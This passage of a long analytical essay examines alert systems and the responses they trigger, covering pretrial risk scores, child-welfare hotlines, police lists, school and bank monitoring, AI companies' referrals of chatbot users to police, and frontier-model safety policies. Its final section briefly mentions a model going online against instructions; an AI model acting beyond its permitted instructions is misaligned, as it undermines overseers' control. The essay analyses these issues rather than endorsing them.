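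The Utah paper develops this into a general objection to risk scores. A score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a judge also needs to know what will happen if she does. Two defendants might each have a 40% risk of missing court. One is careless and would turn up if he had money at stake. The other has no transport, and bail would make it harder for him to keep his job. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would behave with or without bail, those whom bail would deter, those who would misbehave either way, and those whom bail would make worse. The judge has a reason to set bail only for the second group, which an accurate risk score can't identify.

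So a rule for responding to high scores may prescribe the wrong response even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The benefit B in the action threshold formula differs from person to person, and the risk score provides no information about it.

Some evidence favours stricter rules. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, find that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their study was not randomised, but it gives reason not to assume that overrides improve decisions. In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone did worse than the judges. Before deciding how strictly to enforce recommendations, a court would need to know whether its tool does better than its judges.

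### Scores for reports of child abuse

When someone phones a child abuse hotline, a worker must decide whether to send an investigator. An investigation is intrusive and can end with the agency taking the child away, but missing a dangerous home can be much worse.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-protection hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the software uses public records to estimate the chance that the child will be removed from home and the chance of another call about the same child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. The rule makes high-scoring cases harder to dismiss but does not discourage workers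 from investigating low-scoring ones.

The choice of what to predict could cause overuse by itself. Removal from home is a decision by the authorities, so software that predicts it partly learns which families they have intervened with in the past. If they were too quick to remove some children, similar families will get high scores and more investigations, even if everyone follows the guidance.

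A technical fault later gave some families the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether the mandatory label appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed after the software arrived, so at least some of them were using it. But workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

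This is reassuring, but it does not show that workers noticed the errors. A worker who ignores the score and judges the case on its merits will also disagree more often with wrong scores than with right ones. Hotline workers had a good basis for their own judgement because they could see the underlying records and knew what the caller had said. Someone who receives only a score would not have this protection. The study was also observational and followed a single agency.

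The best evidence on the effects of showing such scores comes from *Better Together?*, a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills that covered 4,681 cases at an American child welfare agency. Some workers could see the scores when deciding which families to investigate, but they still made the final decision. Child injuries that led to hospital admission fell by 29%, and the agency scrutinised Black children less.

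Grimon and Mills found that workers with the software became less likely to investigate families with high predicted risk and more likely to investigate those with low predicted risk. This is almost the opposite of what one might expect if high scores made workers investigate out of fear. The workers seem to have used the software to direct their attention to other relevant information, and then chosen children who were in greater danger for reasons the score did not capture. Simulations suggested that the workers and software together did better than the software would have done alone.

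If this is right, it is evidence against the overuse claim. The workers had discretion and did not focus on high-scoring families, and the children appear to have been safer. A rule to investigate every family above a certain score might have done more harm than good. Hospital admissions are a better measure of harm than the agency's own records because the agency does not decide which children are admitted.

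Still, admissions for injury are rare, so the 29% probably rests on a small number of children, and the true effect could be much smaller. It is surprising that a score would improve decisions by making people less likely to follow it. I don't expect every agency to get the same result, particularly one with less experienced workers or less time to discuss each case.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

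This trial does show a risk score leading to more drastic action, since foster care is among the most severe interventions, though the additional placements were concentrated on the children who seemed to need them most. The fall in later reports is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks, because neighbours no longer see a child who has left home and so have no concerns to report. To judge whether the additional placements were overuse, we would want to know how these children fared years later compared with similar children who stayed with their parents.

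The two trials involve different decisions. An investigation is partly a verification step, although a frightening one. It lets a worker act on a doubtful case without immediately breaking up a family, and the agency can learn more before it does anything irreversible. Eiermann and colleagues' finding that caseworkers respond mainly to extreme scores fits Northampton better than it fits Grimon and Mills's trial, which is another reason not to generalise from either.

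### A list of names for Chicago's police

In 2013 Chicago's police department began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom software rated at especially high risk of involvement in a killing. The software relied heavily on whom people had been arrested with. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot and report that district commanders received the names with little practical guidance on what to do with them, and that headquarters rarely followed up.

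The researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and examined homicide trends across the city. People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed, but were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot did not change the city's homicide rate.

More arrests with no reduction in violence is what critics of bare alerts predict, but the study did not count wrongful arrests. Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers used the list to find suspects after shootings, which would be understandable when nobody has explained how to prevent the shootings. Some of the people arrested may well have been guilty, and solving more shootings would be a benefit. The people on the list may also have been more dangerous than the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure.

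The list was also a poor guide to who would be murdered. Only 3 of the roughly 400 people murdered in the following year were on it. People on the list were murdered at nearly 50 times the average rate for Chicago, but that was still only about 0.7% of them. Even an excellent response to the names could have prevented very few of the city's murders, so the failure should not be blamed entirely on missing guidance.

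Other cities have given police much clearer instructions for responding to people at high risk of violence. In focused deterrence, police and community members meet the people involved, offer them help such as job placements, and warn them that further shootings will bring swift enforcement. Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan (2018) reviewed 24 evaluations and found moderate reductions in crime on average. None of the evaluations was randomised, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Chicago would plausibly have done better with a plan like this, although these programmes usually start from detectives' knowledge of particular gangs rather than a software-generated list.

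Chicago stopped using its risk models in 2019. In a January 2020 report, the city's inspector general criticised the unreliable scores, the inadequate training, and the models' potential to raise people's scores for arrests that had never led to a conviction. If officers arrest people because they are on the list, and those arrests raise their scores, the original scores will appear to have been correct.

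### Software that reads students' messages

Many American schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. It may alert a counsellor, a headteacher or, outside school hours, the police. Responses can range from a conversation with the student to arrest or involuntary admission to a psychiatric ward.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that one such system had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in the school district of Lawrence, Kansas. Staff judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. A positive predictive value of about one in three compares well with the medical alerts described earlier. It is easily high enough to justify a counsellor asking a student how she is, but not sending armed officers to her home.

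Some schools' responses go much further. The Associated Press also reported that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in an online chat, and she spent the night in jail. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, 44% of teachers whose schools used monitoring software said police had contacted at least one student because of it.

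These reports show that false alarms and police visits happen, but they don't show how often the software causes an unnecessary visit. A survey of teachers can count the same incident many times, and the families of students whom an alert saved may prefer not to speak to journalists. Some of the 72 students in Florida may have been in real danger. School staff told a RAND team that studied the software in 2023 about students at imminent risk whom they would otherwise have missed, but the team found little rigorous evidence of the software's accuracy or benefits. No study seems to have compared similar schools with and without the alerts and counted both suicides and police contacts.

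State law prescribed the response in the Tennessee case. A law passed in 2023 requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. It includes no verification step and leaves little room for a teacher who knows the child to decide that she was joking. Requiring a trained member of staff to read the whole conversation first would probably have prevented the arrest without putting anyone in danger.

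If an alert about self-harm arrives at midnight and the counsellor is asleep, a police officer may be the only person who can check on the student. To prescribe a less drastic first response, the school would have to pay someone to be available at night, or at least phone the parents before it calls the police.

### Bank reports and Takáts's model

Banks run software that flags unusual transactions, and staff then decide whether each one looks like money laundering. American banks generally must report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more to the government within 30 days. The law therefore prescribes the response to a well-founded suspicion, but the bank has to decide how much suspicion is enough. It faces fines if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, and essentially no penalty for reporting an innocent one.

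The economist Előd Takáts showed how such fines can make reports useless, in a model he compared to the story of the boy who cried wolf. Banks see how suspicious a transaction looks, while the government sees only which transactions they report and must choose which to investigate. As fines rise, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions that look less suspicious. In the extreme case they report everything, and the government learns no more than if they had reported nothing.

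A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that a report costs the bank $100 to prepare, and that the authorities discover 10% of the criminal transactions it fails to report. If the fine is F and the probability of laundering is p, the bank will report when

p × 0.1 × F > 100.

With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being criminal, and raising the fine to $10 million lowers that threshold to 0.01%.

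Now suppose the government can investigate 500 reports and has no way of ranking them. Under the lower fine, it receives 1,000 reports, 100 of which are true, and uncovers about 50 crimes. Under the higher fine, it receives 50,000 reports, 150 of which are true. The banks have reported 50% more crimes, but the government finds only one or two of them.

Each bank in this example judges the probabilities correctly and responds sensibly to its incentives, so better training would not help. A clearer order to report would not help either, because the fine already enforces reporting. Takáts recommends smaller fines or charging banks a fee for each report. A fee would help, even though the government wants information, because it gives banks a reason not to report their weakest suspicions. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would restore the 1% threshold even with the $10 million fine.

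The model is less worrying if the government can sort reports easily. Investigators can search a database of reports for someone they already suspect, and even a weak report may then be useful. In that case, extra reports still waste the banks' money and expose innocent customers' affairs, but they make serious cases less hard to find than Takáts feared.

American banks now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and the follow-up figure excludes searches that investigators make without contacting the bank. But the figures are what we would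 expect if banks report defensively. Takáts also found that American data fitted his predictions, though a rise in reports after a rise in fines could partly reflect better software or more crime.

Closing a customer's account is the more damaging response, and banks do lack instructions on when to do it. The law generally requires banks to report suspicious activity, but it doesn't require them to close the account. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about four in five banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns. Suspicious activity reports on the account were a common reason. The survey could not show how many of these customers had done anything wrong. Banks usually cannot tell a customer about a report, so an innocent customer has little chance to explain the activity.

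The cost of keeping the accounts seems to be a more important cause of these closures than the missing guidance. Suppose a small business earns its bank $200 a year in profit, and reviewing its unusual but lawful cash deposits costs $500. The bank is better off closing the account even if it is almost certain that the owner is honest, and the risk of a fine gives it another reason to do so. An instruction to consider each customer individually would add to the cost of the review. Making it cheaper to clear a customer might help more. In October 2025 American regulators took a small step in this direction by confirming that banks need not document every decision not to file a report.

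## Monitors that flag misuse of AI systems

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to scan conversations for signs of planned violence, child abuse and other misuse. Staff then decide, much as bank staff do, whether to dismiss the alert, close the account or tell the police. A referral, meaning a report that a company makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative, may save a life. It may also send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. The public argument over these referrals began in February 2026 with a case of too little intervention, when a user whom OpenAI had banned but not reported killed eight people in Canada.

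### What happens to a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with signs of violence on ChatGPT. Automated tools first look for suspicious content. Some compare it with blocklists or digital fingerprints of known files, while others use AI models to judge what a user means. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on.

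When OpenAI bans a user, it closes all of that person's accounts, and the user can appeal. It reserves deeper investigation for a small number of users whose cases show signs of serious real-world harm. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

| Step | What decides it | Fixed criteria or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Matches with known material, or signals from AI models | Fixed for known material; otherwise it depends on where OpenAI sets its thresholds |
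| Human review | Usage policies, read in context | Written policies, but judgement about intent |
| Dismissal | Low risk, or no breach of policy | Judgement |
| Ban | Breach of usage policies | Fixed penalty, but judgement about whether there was a breach |
| Deeper investigation | "Structured criteria" for the level of risk | Fixed to some degree, but OpenAI does not list the criteria |
| Referral to police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Judgement, under criteria that OpenAI calls flexible |

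This is close to a complete prescribed response, but it states no time limit for a referral and leaves the most serious decision to judgement. In November 2026, Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport, England, that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

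Flexible criteria are useful because few people who plan an attack will tell a chatbot whom they mean to kill, how and when. But two reviewers may apply them differently to the same conversation, and an outsider can't check whether either followed the rule.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, seems to use similar steps. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* describes a Florida arrest report in which Anthropic's software flagged a conversation and a human team reviewed it and contacted the police. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* quotes an Anthropic privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, that allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's standard for referrals,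 because it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, requiring a danger of death or serious physical injury.

A privacy policy sets the limit on what a company may disclose, but its staff may disclose much less. Anthropic's policy therefore does not establish that it refers people more readily.

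### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They banned the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

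On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were children. About 25 other people were injured.

When the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to stop banned users from returning. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had relaxed its criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (Global News, 2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about exactly when the change took effect. The date matters because a company that has just relaxed its criteria could review the users it banned under the old ones. *Why Forcing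 AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (Diab, 2026) says that OpenAI agreed to do this only after the shooting.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. In September 2026 British Columbia sued him and the company, alleging that OpenAI had detected violent exchanges in which the killer planned the attack but failed to warn the police. The province wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services, and to release the conversations, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, a French report. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites a Wall Street Journal story in which whistleblowers claimed that senior leaders overruled staff who recommended calling the police. If this is true, some of the reviewers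 thought either that the case met the threshold or that the threshold was wrong.

Tumbler Ridge is therefore an alleged failure to act under an existing threshold, not an example of overuse or of an alert without a prescribed response. OpenAI had an alert, a human check, a rule for bans and a standard for referrals, and by its own account its staff applied them. The referral standard seems to have kept the company from making a referral that, in hindsight, most people wish it had made.

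Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Diab points out that the police already knew the killer well. They had visited her home several times because of her mental health and had seized guns from the household, which the lawful owner later petitioned to get back. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police might therefore have learned little from a few disturbing chats, but the chats could also have been decisive, because officers who knew about both the guns and the chats would have had a stronger reason to keep the guns out of the house.

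It is also hard to say whether the old threshold was too high. Hindsight makes the account look obviously dangerous. To judge the threshold fairly, we would need to know how many other people wrote similar things, lost their accounts and never hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter does not give this number, so we can't tell from this case how many needless referrals a lower threshold would have produced.

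### How blame could produce too many referrals

The case may push AI companies towards needless referrals to the police, because it raises the penalty for ignoring a true alert in the earlier model of blame and effort. Before 2026 this penalty was largely hypothetical. Since then, Canadian ministers have summoned OpenAI's executives, one of them has called its decision "an egregious human error", and a province has sued it. Needless referrals mainly burden the user and the police.

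Suppose a referral to the police costs a company $1,000 in staff time, and the company must pay $100 million in damages for an attack only if it didn't report the attacker. If it cares only about money, it will report anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack. Almost all of the people it reports near that threshold will be harmless. The banks' defensive reports create the same problem, except that these referrals lead to police visits rather than paperwork.

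Real companies have reasons to limit how often they report users to the police. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect privacy, and a few stories about armed police confronting innocent users could drive customers away.

The only published count of referrals seems low. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. O'Leary describes ChatGPT as a service for hundreds of millions of people, so this is probably around one referral per million users, or fewer. A company that reported everyone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of violence would presumably report far more people. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. We can't tell whether referrals rose after the shooting, let alone whether any rise was excessive.

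### What became of the known referrals

News reports describe at least five cases in 2026 in which the police learned of a threatening conversation with a chatbot and no attack had taken place.

| Place and chatbot | What the user reportedly wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach County, Florida (ChatGPT) | Plans to kill a former girlfriend | Arrest, guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil (ChatGPT) | Plans to kill his son and attack others | 54 days in custody, no charge by mid-September |
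| San Antonio, Texas (Claude) | Queries about a shooting at a nearby school | Arrest and felony charge |
| San Francisco, California (Claude) | Threat to kill or harm Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest and no charge |
| Lee County, Florida (Claude) | Threat to shoot up a sheriff's office | Arrest and felony charge |

In the Palm Beach case, detectives checked the alert before the arrest. According to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, OpenAI reported the user to the FBI, which passed the conversations to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with text messages he had sent to the woman, found the same pattern in both, and concluded that the threat was credible. OpenAI could not have made this comparison because it did not have the text messages.

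In one Brazilian case, police did much of their checking after the arrest. *Brezilyalı çiftçi, ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürme planını yazınca tutuklandı*, a Turkish report that draws on BBC News Brasil, describes the arrest of a farmer over messages to ChatGPT about a plan to kill his son. The FBI passed OpenAI's information to the Brazilian authorities, and local police detained the man on 19 June. A search of his home turned up a knotted rope and bottles of various substances. The police then began examining his phone to find out whether he had done anything beyond typing. He was released in August, with an electronic tag and a ban on contact with his son, because the investigation was taking too long. He denies that he wanted to hurt the boy. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies.

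This may or may not have been overuse. With an eight-year-old apparently in danger, few police forces would have waited to finish examining a phone before acting. But keeping the father away from the boy while they investigated might have protected the boy with much less harm than 54 days in custody. OpenAI's October announcement linked to a report of this case to support its claim that referrals help to disrupt violent plots, but the case is weak support because the investigation had not yet led to a charge.

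The San Francisco case is the only one of the five that ended without an arrest. The user had said he had bought a rifle, so a police visit may have been reasonable even if he never meant to use it. The case may also be unusual because he threatened the head of the company that reported him.

These outcomes don't show how often referrals are right. Cases usually become public because of an arrest, so the list probably leaves out many that ended with a short conversation at the user's door. An arrest also doesn't prove that the user was dangerous. Florida makes it a crime to send or post a written threat to kill in a way that lets another person see it, and a conviction under that law doesn't show that the person would have carried out the threat. Tom's Hardware suggests that a conversation with a chatbot may count as such a threat, in which case the words that led to the referral may also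 be most of the evidence for the crime.

No AI company seems to have published a count of false referrals. OpenAI has not said how many of its roughly 200 referrals led to arrests or charges, or which countries they went to. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular figures.

Companies also publish counts of emergency government requests for user data, which are easy to mistake for referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests between January and June 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten and disclosed data in response to one. Anthropic reported none in that period, and its report does not count the referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

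A useful report would give the number of conversations that reached each step, from the first automated flag to the referral, and what the police found in each case. The company can't include those findings unless the police share them. Without this feedback, its reviewers will hear about the attacks they failed to report but seldom about the harmless people they did report, so it will be hard for them to learn where to set the threshold.

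### Counting reports of child abuse material

OpenAI publishes much more about its reports of child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report any such material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI filed 75,027 of these reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%.

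The totals could have risen because ChatGPT gained users, because more of them uploaded illegal images, or because the software found a larger share of the same images. The increase therefore doesn't show that the monitor improved or that it began to flag innocent users. The number of reports can also differ from the number of users reported, since OpenAI may file several reports about one person or picture, and the total includes supplementary reports that add information about serious cases.

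The totals also do not show how many reports concerned real abuse material or what happened to the people reported. A rise or fall in the number of reports does not establish whether a monitor has become more or less accurate.

The number of flags a monitor raises is a poor measure of how well it finds abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released software, developed with the national center, that scores images for signs of abuse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner organisations, the software flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the older method flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, including the same number of abusive images, so the positive predictive value would rise from 20% to 38%. This fits the report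 that its flags were twice as likely to be true. These figures come from early tests and may not hold for ordinary traffic.

Reports of abuse images are also a poor model for reports of threats. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and a reviewer can confirm the match if the image is already known. But a reviewer who reads a violent conversation has to predict what a stranger will do.

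### Responses short of the police

AI companies have an unusual number of cheap responses to an alert, because they control the service that the user is talking to.

The mildest response is to refuse the request. If ChatGPT declines to explain how to build a bomb to someone writing a thriller, the writer loses little, so the threshold for refusing can be very low. OpenAI also trains its models to answer neutral questions about violence but leave out operational detail, which further reduces the harm of a false alarm. However, models don't refuse every dangerous request. HeadTopics reports a test by the research group Tech Against Terrorism in which ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. The refusal rate alone does not show how useful the remaining answers would have been to a terrorist.

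A company could also pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. This makes sense when the danger lies in the help the model gives, as with hacking, because it limits what malicious users get without refusing innocent ones. It does little when the danger doesn't depend on the model's help, as when a man who already owns a gun tells a chatbot whom he wants to shoot.

Interrupting the user is a stronger response. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. The following month it announced on-screen warnings for users who ask for sexual material involving children. The warnings direct users to specialised support and come with a 24-hour suspension. A mistaken suspension of this kind inconveniences the user for a day, without anyone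 being sent to their home.

A permanent ban protects a company's service better than it protects the people the banned user might attack. As Tumbler Ridge showed, the company can no longer see whether the user is becoming more dangerous unless it finds their next account. The user may also move to another company's chatbot.

The company also learns nothing more about the user from these measures. To verify an alert, it needs someone who knows him. OpenAI may notify parents when its system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account. Since July 2026 it has also told parents when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A mother may know at once that her son is quoting a film, or that his uncle's rifle is missing, but she can help only if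 the message arrives. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports a study by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user may need support. This could help someone who is suicidal. It is less promising for someone who plans to attack others, since he is unlikely to name a person who would stop him and may name the person he wants to hurt.

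OpenAI also plans to give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, whether or not they show any sign of violence. This avoids having to guess who is dangerous, but it slightly inconveniences every teenager and any adult the software mistakes for one. Adults can correct the mistake by proving their age.

OpenAI's October announcement does not give the numbers of chats ended, accounts paused, accounts banned, or adults wrongly treated as teenagers. The public figures for 2026 also do not show how many violence flags were false or how many banned users appealed successfully. The latest transparency report that OpenAI lists under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, covers 2025.

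Even a complete count of successful appeals would reveal only some of the false bans. Many people who lose an account unfairly will open another instead of appealing, and the company may reject some appeals that it should accept. A random sample of bans, reviewed by someone who did not know the original decision, would give a better estimate.

### Whether the law should require referrals

American law allows an online service to disclose a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, but does not require it to. Van Dort argues that this leaves the public dependent on each company's discretion. She proposes a duty to report, modelled on the one for child abuse material. When a company's software flagged a serious threat, the company would send it to a tipline, and independent experts would help decide which threats the police should see. The EU already requires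 online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argues that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. A common rule would at least mean that a threat to a school got the same response whichever chatbot the user chose.

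Diab, by contrast, thinks that chatbot companies are badly placed to predict violence. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons as well as their words. A chatbot company usually has only the words, and its users also write fiction, play games and vent. A legal duty to report threats would encourage the company to pass on every ambiguous case, and the police would then have to find the context that the company lacked. People might also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts if they expected a police report, which could remove a harmless outlet.

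Diab accepts that an expert body between the companies and the police would reduce needless reports, but objects that it too would work from fragments of conversation. This seems too pessimistic, because a public body could ask the police whether a user had a history of violence or guns at home, which OpenAI can't easily do. At Tumbler Ridge, nobody had both the user's history, which the police held, and the conversations, which OpenAI held. But officials would be looking into the private lives of many people who had done nothing wrong, so the body would need strict limits on which cases it examined and how long it kept the records.

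Van Dort's version has a different weakness, which is that the tipline would receive alerts no human had checked if companies had to pass on whatever their software flagged. At banks, staff dismiss most alerts before filing any reports. The tipline would have to hire staff to do the checking that company employees do now, or it would fall behind.

Supporters and critics of a duty to report threats partly agree about Tumbler Ridge, the case that started the argument. Van Dort concedes that a law might not settle cases like this one, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it had. She would like the police to hear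 about real concerns even when the danger is not imminent, but says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

The dispute is therefore largely about whether a threat must be imminent before the law requires a report. A law limited to imminent threats would have done little to change the June 2025 decision. Dropping that limit would also cover an unknown number of people who are angry, unwell or writing fiction. OpenAI could apply the broader rule to past conversations and publish how many users it would have reported. Until someone does this, neither side can say how many police visits there would be for each attack prevented.

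In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that companies should start by publishing their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. Outsiders could then judge a company by whether it followed a sensible procedure, instead of by the one case in which the procedure failed, though publishing this information would not directly stop any attack.

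### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would ban social media accounts for children under 16, and it also covers chatbots. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content or behave harmfully, and be transparent about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, such as a user who intends to harm themselves or others.

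The government's list of duties does not include reporting such users to the police. The bill is closer to Geist's proposal than to Van Dort's. It would not make companies search for harmful content, as Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* explains, though regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material. The maximum penalty for a company would be C$20 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

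The bill would cover only chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user, and it is unclear which ones qualify. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, an analysis by a Canadian law firm, finds that ChatGPT and Claude meet the other four parts of the definition and that this part is the least certain. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended, general-purpose assistants could well fall within it.

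A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. It could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, a summary by an alliance of advertising lawyers. This may be the most important part of the bill for referrals. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release defendants seems to have worked partly by protecting judges from blame when a release went wrong. Guidance on when a company need not call the police could protect its reviewers in the same way, especially as the bill allows companies to defend themselves by showing due diligence. If the guidance lists only the cases they must report, reviewers would still have strong reason to report doubtful ones too.

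The bill is not yet law. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the House of Commons debated it in October and that the Heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Geist criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. The committee was still reviewing the bill on 24 November, when Schuler published *OpenMedia to CHPC*, in which a digital rights group asks for changes, including a more independent commission.

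Officials said in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. On that schedule, the regulator would not be ready until the end of 2028, and chatbot companies in Canada will probably keep choosing their own thresholds until then.

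## Warnings that an AI system itself may be dangerous

AI companies get warnings about their own models as well as flags about what users might do. A capability test may show that a model could do great damage, such as by breaking into well-protected computers, but not whether it would ever do so unprompted. Or staff may discover that a model has acted outside its instructions, such as by going online when told not to. That shows how the model behaved once, but not how much damage it could do.

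A company can respond to either warning by restricting access to the model, pausing its training or withholding its release. By doing so, it mainly loses time and money, and its customers have to wait for a useful product. A paused training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so a mistaken pause is easier to undo than a caesarean or an arrest.

### When the companies' rules call for a delay

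OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two danger levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

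Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to work similarly, requiring safeguards for each level of capability. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps the old requirements mainly as industry-wide recommendations and commits Anthropic to a delay only in certain competitive situations.

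| Policy | When the company must delay | What ends the delay | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model may have reached Critical | Adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Safeguards for the next level are not ready | The required safeguards | Anthropic could revise the policy |
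| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | It has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead over its rivals | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The lead disappears |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | It has such a model, and all rivals at that level have strong safety measures | Matching the rivals' safety | Evidence about the rivals is not strong enough |

AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the exception in OpenAI's policy, so both companies' current policies allow exceptions that depend on what their rivals do.

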